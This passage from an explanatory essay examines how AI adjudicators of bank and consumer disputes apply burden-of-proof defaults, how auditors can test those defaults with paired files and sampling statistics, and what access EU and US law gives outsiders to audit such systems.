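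Designers should put the assigned burdens, deadlines and consequences in code, and use the language model to read statements, draft requests and assess the evidence. Code should also compare the requested records with the uploaded files before any default decision. Otherwise, a party could lose for failing to send a document that it had uploaded but the model missed.

### Requests that never end

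A model told to look for gaps can nearly always find another gap, and it may also ask for the wrong thing. Afane and colleagues cite QuestBench, a test in which models chose the right clarifying question only 40% to 50% of the time, even for problems they could solve when given all the information. In MediQ, a simulation of medical consultations, prompting models to ask questions made their diagnoses 11% less accurate than having them answer immediately.

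The adjudicator can limit its requests to expected records that could change the ruling, and send at most one follow-up unless a person approves more. When the deadline passes, it resolves any remaining doubt against the party that bears the burden of persuasion.

Delay usually helps whoever has the money, so a bank that needs extra time to find its logs should credit the customer's account while she waits. Otherwise, it could gain by answering every request slowly and incompletely.

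### Thousands of irrelevant pages

A bank asked for one day's logs could respond with 5,000 pages of system records. An AI adjudicator might read them with little effort, but it could miss the one important entry, and the customer would struggle to check its work. A specific request helps because the adjudicator can reject a reply that does not answer it.

Dutch civil procedure has another safeguard, which Prakken and Sartor call the *burden of claiming*. A party must state the facts it relies on at the first possible stage, and the court cannot accept a fact in that party's favor if the party never claimed it. An adjudicator could likewise require the bank to identify the entry it relies on and explain what that entry proves. If the bank refuses, submitting many records should not satisfy its burden of production.

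The same strictness would be unfair to a customer who uploads forty unlabelled screenshots. She may not know which one matters, and the adjudicator can easily sort them for her. It should then tell both sides which screenshots it used, so the bank can respond.

### Records that the holder could have changed

A log is weaker evidence if the bank could have edited it before sending it. In Prakken and Sartor's logic, a party can attack the link between a source and a conclusion without proving the opposite. For example, showing that a witness is the victim's friend weakens the witness's testimony but doesn't prove that the events never happened. Similarly, the customer could point out that bank staff can edit the log, and wouldn't have to prove what the original showed.

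Carneades makes the choice of burden explicit. If the log's integrity is an assumption, the bank must support it once the customer questions it, but if tampering is an exception, the customer must first produce some evidence of it. Gordon and colleagues treat an expert's unreliability as an exception because it is easier to find examples of unreliable behaviour than to prove that none exist. They base this on the general principle that the party with better access to evidence should produce it. However, a customer cannot inspect the bank's systems for past tampering, so in this case the principle favours treating the log's integrity as an assumption.

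The drawback is that every customer could then question every log. The bank can make these challenges quicker to settle by keeping records that are easy to verify. When it creates a log, it could send an outside body a *cryptographic hash*, a short code calculated from the file that would almost certainly change if anyone edited the file. The adjudicator could recalculate the code and compare it with the stored one in seconds. A match would show that nobody had changed the log since the code was sent, but not that the original entry was correct. To check the entry itself, the adjudicator needs an independent record, such as the phone company's evidence of where the customer's phone was.

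## How can the default be audited?

A company can state one burden-of-proof default while its AI adjudicator follows another. The *declared default* is the rule in the company's policy, contract or prompt. An auditor can find the default the system follows only by checking who loses when a record that would decide the dispute is missing.

The two can differ without anyone intending it, because the model may ignore an instruction or the software around it may add a rule. Yang and colleagues describe such a rule in their experiment, where pairs of AI judges debated which of two answers, A or B, was better. If the program could not read a judge's first verdict, it recorded a vote for A. The program did not save the judges' raw replies, so the researchers could not tell how often this had happened. In a bank's system, a line of code that recorded every unreadable reply as "claim refused" would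 put a burden on customers that no policy or prompt mentions.

### Paired tests

In a paired test, the auditor runs two versions of a file that differ in one respect and compares the rulings. The auditor needs to be able to submit files to the system but doesn't need to see its code.

The basic test is to remove the record that would decide the dispute and see who wins. For the $900 transfer, the auditor could prepare three versions of the complaint. In the first, the bank's login log shows an unfamiliar device, and in the second, it shows the customer's usual phone. If the system rules the same way on both, it is ignoring the log, and the auditor should report that as a separate fault. The third version replaces the log with a note that the bank received a request for it and let the deadline pass. Without that note, the system might be right to defer its decision. With it, the ruling shows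 which party bears the burden of proof.

The auditor then repeats the test with files in which the customer holds the deciding record, such as the call history in a dispute over whether a caller posed as the bank. If the auditor removed only bank records, they could not distinguish a system that rules against whoever fails to produce a record from one that always favours customers.

Swapping the parties' roles shows whether the system is ruling against whoever makes the claim. In the original dispute, the customer asks for $900. In the swapped version, the bank has already credited her account and wants the money back. American debit-card law puts the burden of persuasion on the bank in both cases, so she should win both if the log is missing. If she loses the original dispute and wins the swapped one, the system is applying the ordinary rule that claimants must prove their claims.

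The auditor can also change who the parties are, for instance by replacing a large bank with a small credit union, as long as the same law still applies. If a company replaced the customer, the American statute would no longer apply and a different ruling could be correct. Document order needs a separate test, because even the stronger judges in Yang and colleagues' study changed some verdicts when the order of two answers was reversed.

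Another test varies whether a well-run bank would have kept the missing record, much as Min and colleagues varied the coverage of a list. An auditor could write two versions of a file that differ in one sentence, which says that well-run banks keep location logs for a year in the first version and delete them after a week in the second. If the declared default excuses a bank for lacking records that no well-run bank would keep, a log missing after three weeks should count against the bank only in the first version. The auditor should count the pairs in which both rulings are right, because a system that always blames the bank would get half of the files right but none of the pairs.

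It also helps to have the system state what each record covers before it rules. When Min and colleagues asked models to do something similar, the first error was in the description of coverage in 45% to 72% of incorrect answers, depending on the model. A developer who found the same pattern would need to improve how the system reads records, because rewriting the burden rule would not fix these errors.

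To test whether padding affects rulings, the auditor adds irrelevant pages to one side's evidence, and then to the other's. Suppose that adding 40 pages of routine system records to the bank's evidence changes 30 of 200 rulings, 22 in the bank's favour and 8 in the customer's. McNemar's test, which Yang and colleagues used to compare judges, uses only the rulings that changed. If the padding favoured neither side, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.6% of the time. The padding therefore probably helps the bank, by a net 14 rulings in 200, or 7 percentage points. An auditor who runs many such tests needs a stricter threshold, because a few results will look uneven by chance.

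### An example with 200 files

The basic measure is the share of cases each party loses when the record that would decide the issue is missing, split by who held that record. Suppose a bank declares that whoever holds the record loses the issue if they ignore a request for it. An auditor tests this rule with 100 files that lack a record held by the bank and 100 that lack a record held by the customer. The results below are invented.

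| Missing record | Files | Bank loses | Customer loses | No ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's login log | 100 | 28 | 62 | 10 |
| The customer's call history | 100 | 9 | 81 | 10 |

Under the declared default, the bank should lose all 100 files in the first row, but it loses only 28. The system applies the rule much more strictly to customers, who lose 81 of the 100 files in which they held the record. The files with no ruling also favour the bank if it keeps the money in the meantime.

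Because 100 files are only a sample of the disputes the system might face, each figure has a margin of error. For a share *p* of *n* files, the usual 95% margin is roughly

*1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).*

For the bank's 28%, this gives a margin of about 9 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 19% and 37%. The gap between the two record holders is 81% minus 28%, or 53 points, with a margin of about 12 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. An auditor needs many more files to detect smaller gaps. Measuring a gap to within 5 points when both rates are near 50% would take about 770 files in each group.

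Rerunning the same files is a poor substitute for adding new ones. Yang and colleagues found that when they queried the same model repeatedly, its errors had a correlation of about 0.7 for MiniMax models and about 0.95 for Qwen models on one dataset. If an adjudicator's rulings had a correlation of 0.7, running 200 files five times would be equivalent to running only about 263 separate files (1,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.7)). Reruns are still useful for finding complaints on which the system rules inconsistently.

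The margin of error covers only chance, so it doesn't allow for test files that are tidier than real complaints, or for a company that gives its system a more generous prompt during the audit. A regulator could reduce both problems by basing the test files on real complaints and mixing them in with live ones. The auditor should also repeat the tests whenever the company changes the model or the prompt.

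### Checking live decisions

Paired tests measure how the system treats a file, but the parties' chances also depend on what happens before the file is complete. An auditor of live decisions can start by counting the cases each type of party loses for lack of evidence and calculating their share of all that type's cases. The count should include refusals that don't mention a default decision, such as those for "insufficient evidence".

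Canadian visa refusals show why auditors should look closely at findings of "insufficient evidence". Immigration officers make the decisions, but they use Chinook, software that displays applicants' details and offers standard reasons for refusal. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) explains that an officer who doubts an applicant's honesty has to raise the concern with the applicant, while one who finds the evidence insufficient can simply refuse. A lawyer for applicants argues that refusals are coming to cite insufficient evidence instead of credibility. If that is right, some applicants are losing the chance to respond because of how the officer words the reason. An auditor should therefore check whether anyone asked for the missing evidence before the refusal.

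The auditor also needs to know how many requests the system sent to each type of party, how many arrived, and how many produced the right record before the deadline. The audit should also compare what the system asked for, because two groups could lose by default equally often even though one had to produce far more evidence to avoid it. In a pending lawsuit against the American insurer State Farm, two Black homeowners cite a 2021 survey in which Black policyholders were 39% more likely than white ones to have to submit extra paperwork. State Farm uses automated tools to route claims and flag possible fraud, but maintains that employees decide each claim individually.

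The best way to check accuracy is for the auditor to draw a random sample of all the cases a party lost for lack of evidence, including those nobody appealed. Someone who doesn't know the original results then decides those cases again with full records.

Suppose the sample contains 150 refused customers. The bank finds the logs for 120 of them, and 24 of those refusals, or 20%, turn out to be wrong. The other 30 could all have been right or all wrong, so the rate for the whole sample is between 16% and 36%, before any allowance for sampling error. The auditor should report that range instead of the 20%, especially if the bank chose which logs to look for. A second sample should cover cases that the bank lost by default, because paying many false claims is also costly.

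A system can follow its declared default and still reach a factually wrong result. If a bank lost because it ignored a request for evidence, the ruling followed the rule even if a log found later shows that the customer made the transfer. The auditor should report separately how often the system followed the rule and how often its results were factually wrong, because a system that always follows its rule but is often wrong needs a different rule.

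### Why appeal figures mislead

Reversals on appeal are easy to count, but they reveal little about cases that nobody appealed. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, patients are suing an American health insurer over nH Predict, a predictive model (not a language model) used in decisions about how much care older patients receive after leaving hospital. Cen and colleagues cite public reports of a roughly 90% error rate. According to the patients' complaint, that figure comes from refusals reversed on appeal, and only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

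If people appeal 0.2% of an insurer's refusals and win 90% of those appeals, the insurer's overall error rate could still be almost anything. Out of 100,000 refusals, 200 people would appeal and 180 would win. The insurer must have been wrong at least 180 times and right at least 20 times, but the appeals don't show whether the other 99,800 refusals were correct. A critic could quote the 90% reversal rate, and the company could reply that appeals had overturned only 0.18% of its refusals.

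The people who appeal are also unlikely to be typical, because some will have stronger cases or more help than people who don't appeal. Cen and colleagues point out that elderly patients may die before they can contest a decision, or may not know how to. A harsh default can even reduce the number of appeals, because someone who never saw the request for evidence may not see the refusal either.

A low reversal rate on appeal is not reassuring if the reviewer reads the same incomplete file and applies the same default. If a bank's log was missing from the original file, it will still be missing on appeal, and the customer will lose again. Appeals are more useful as a warning. For example, a sudden rise in successful appeals from one bank's customers could mean that the bank has stopped sending a particular record.

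### What outsiders can legally obtain

A bank can audit its own AI adjudicator at any time, but customers, researchers and regulators depend on the law for access. In the EU, the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The credit agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An auditor looks for the same kind of conflict between a declared default and the system's rulings.

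The court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", in a form she could understand. A company does not have to hand over its whole algorithm, and a complex formula alone would not be enough. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. For the bank customer, a useful explanation would be whether she would have won if the file had contained a log showing an unfamiliar device.

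A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The court that set this requirement also ruled that Austria could not have a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

The right has two limits for an audit. First, it applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank could argue that the right doesn't apply because an employee approved the AI's draft. That argument may fail if the employee merely signed, because in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court treated a score as an automated decision when another company relied on it heavily. Second, each explanation covers only one person's case. A consumer group could collect and compare hundreds of explanations, but the people who volunteered might not be typical.

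The EU's AI Act will help regulators more than individuals. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, as well as AI used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution", which means settling disputes outside court, for example by arbitration (European Union, 2024). The duties for these systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment published in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

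Having a human sign off on decisions will probably not remove a system from the high-risk category. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats human oversight as a duty for high-risk systems, not as a reason to exempt them. The Act exempts some low-risk tools, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for an assessment. Another law firm, Cuatrecasas, says the Commission wants these exemptions read narrowly. Software that indexes exhibits could qualify, but a system that drafts the award would be much less likely to.

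Under Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the Act, a high-risk system must record events automatically, and the companies that supply and use it must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Authorities can ask to see these logs. These duties will make an audit easier, but the Act does not specifically require a log to show which party held a missing record or which burden rule the system applied. Six months is also short, since a customer may take longer to complain, lose and find a lawyer. A company that wants an auditable system should record the burden rule for every issue and keep the logs until the deadline for legal action has passed.

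The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647* covers bodies that settle disputes between consumers and businesses out of court. If such a body uses automated means in its decision-making, it must tell the parties in advance and let them ask for a qualified person to review the outcome. According to the preamble, this includes decisions about whether to accept a case, but not purely administrative or technical tasks. National authorities must also check how the bodies work. EU countries must adopt the necessary laws by 20 March 2028 and apply them from 20 September 2028.

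None of this requires a dispute body to publish its burden-of-proof default or how often each side loses under it. The directive also contains a default that can favour a silent business. A dispute body asks the business whether it will take part. If the business doesn't answer, normally within 20 working days, the body may treat its silence as a refusal and close the case, so the consumer gets no decision and may have to go to court. This rule does not apply if the business has to take part or the body can decide without its agreement. An auditor should count such closures alongside losses by default, because they leave the consumer in much the same position.

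The biggest gap is in companies' in-house complaint systems. The EU's rules on consumer dispute bodies do not cover them, and a bank's internal decision on a refund may not count as alternative dispute resolution under the AI Act. A bank that decides its own customers' complaints may therefore face fewer of these duties than an independent body, despite its conflict of interest.

### When the company controls the proof

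Someone who sues over a biased default may have to prove it with evidence that only the company has. Cen and colleagues call this the *privatization of proof*. The company can demand that a claimant justify her request for access while controlling the information she needs to do so. For example, if a customer suspects that a bank's system refuses claims whenever the bank omits its logs, the court may want some evidence of that pattern before it orders disclosure, but the evidence is in the bank's records.

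Courts have often accepted a general description of a system in place of access to it. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed access to the source code of TrueAllele, conventional software that analyses DNA evidence in criminal cases. The courts declined to order disclosure in 21. In a California case, the court relied partly on published studies of the software's reliability. A New Jersey court that later granted access noted that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven studies before it and had been involved in the seventh.

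The New Jersey defendant could also point to FST, a similar program whose source code another court had ordered disclosed. An audit of that code had found that FST left out some of the DNA data, a step not described in its published method. Leaving out the data later proved to overstate the likelihood of guilt. A bank's description of its burden rule could be incomplete in the same way, even if the bank believed it.

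Cen and colleagues identify seven kinds of access that companies usually have and their challengers lack. The right-hand column applies each kind to an audit of a burden-of-proof default.

| Source of asymmetry | Why an auditor might need it |
|---|---|
| Model | To submit test files to the version that decided the cases |
| Data | To check whether the developer trained the system on the test files |
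| Documentation | To find the declared default, the prompts and the reasons for them |
| Logs of use | To count requests, replies and losses by default |
| Expertise | To ask for the right material and challenge technical explanations |
| Computing power | To run thousands of files |
| Infrastructure | To run the model with the same search tools and code as in live cases |

One kind of access can often replace another. An auditor who can submit enough test files may not need the source code, and detailed logs may partly make up for losing access to a retired model. Logs are harder to replace, because testing cannot show which requests a bank ignored last year. In one of the Chinook cases, the applicant could not obtain the spreadsheets because the immigration department deleted them daily.

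To decide how much access to order, Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test:

1. The court asks whether the claimant is unable to prove her case with what she has, but could prove it with the company's level of access. If not, the request fails.
2. The court divides the benefit of the requested access by its risk to the company. It compares the result with the same ratio for the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the claim. The request passes if its ratio is at least as high.
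3. The company may offer an alternative, such as supervised testing, if this would be just as useful for proving the claim and has at least as good a ratio.

The benefit is what it would cost the claimant to create equivalent access herself, and the risk reflects the size and likelihood of a possible loss. Suppose the minimum access for the bank customer's claim is running test files on the system, which has a benefit of $60,000 and a risk of $20,000, a ratio of 3. A request for the prompts and a year of anonymised decisions passes because its benefit is $200,000 and its risk is $50,000, a ratio of 4. A request for the model itself fails because its benefit is $3 million and its risk is $10 million, a ratio of 0.3.

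The formula is less precise than it looks, because a court would struggle to estimate these amounts and the company knows much more about the risk than the claimant does. Replacement cost is also a rough measure of benefit, since something expensive to reproduce may prove very little. Cen and colleagues chose it because nobody can know in advance how much the access will help prove the claim. The test is more useful for its starting point, which is that a claimant with a recognised legal claim should get at least the access needed to reproduce it.

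Developers object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. Cen and colleagues count confidentiality as a risk in the second step and allow safeguards in the third, but they reject a separate exception because developers could use a vague one to block every request. The concern is still reasonable for an AI adjudicator. If a bank published its full prompt, dishonest customers could learn which story produces a refund. An auditor bound to secrecy could examine the prompt while the public saw only the burden rule.

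Another common objection, sometimes a fair one, is that audits take too much work. In the *New York Times*'s copyright case against Microsoft and OpenAI, OpenAI gave the newspapers' lawyers two virtual machines on which to search its training data. The *Times* said it had spent more than 150 hours searching when results on one machine disappeared, and each side blamed the other. The newspapers then sent OpenAI a request that, by OpenAI's count, would have required it to confirm or deny nearly 500 million statements. The dispute shows that controlled access can leave the claimant with most of the work, and that a claimant can ask for too much. An auditor who works on a company's machines should at least keep an independent copy of the results.

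A bank would find it hard to argue that running 200 short test files on an AI adjudicator is too expensive, but reviving a retired model or searching old backups could cost much more. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an American employment case involving emails on backup tapes, the court used a sample to judge whether restoring more tapes would be worthwhile, and made the employee pay part of the cost. An auditor could similarly begin with the 200 test files and ask for old decisions only if the results show a gap.

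Under the third step, a company that considers its secrets too valuable to disclose can also accept an adverse inference. The bank could keep its prompts and logs private, but the court could then infer that its system refuses customers when the bank's own records are missing.
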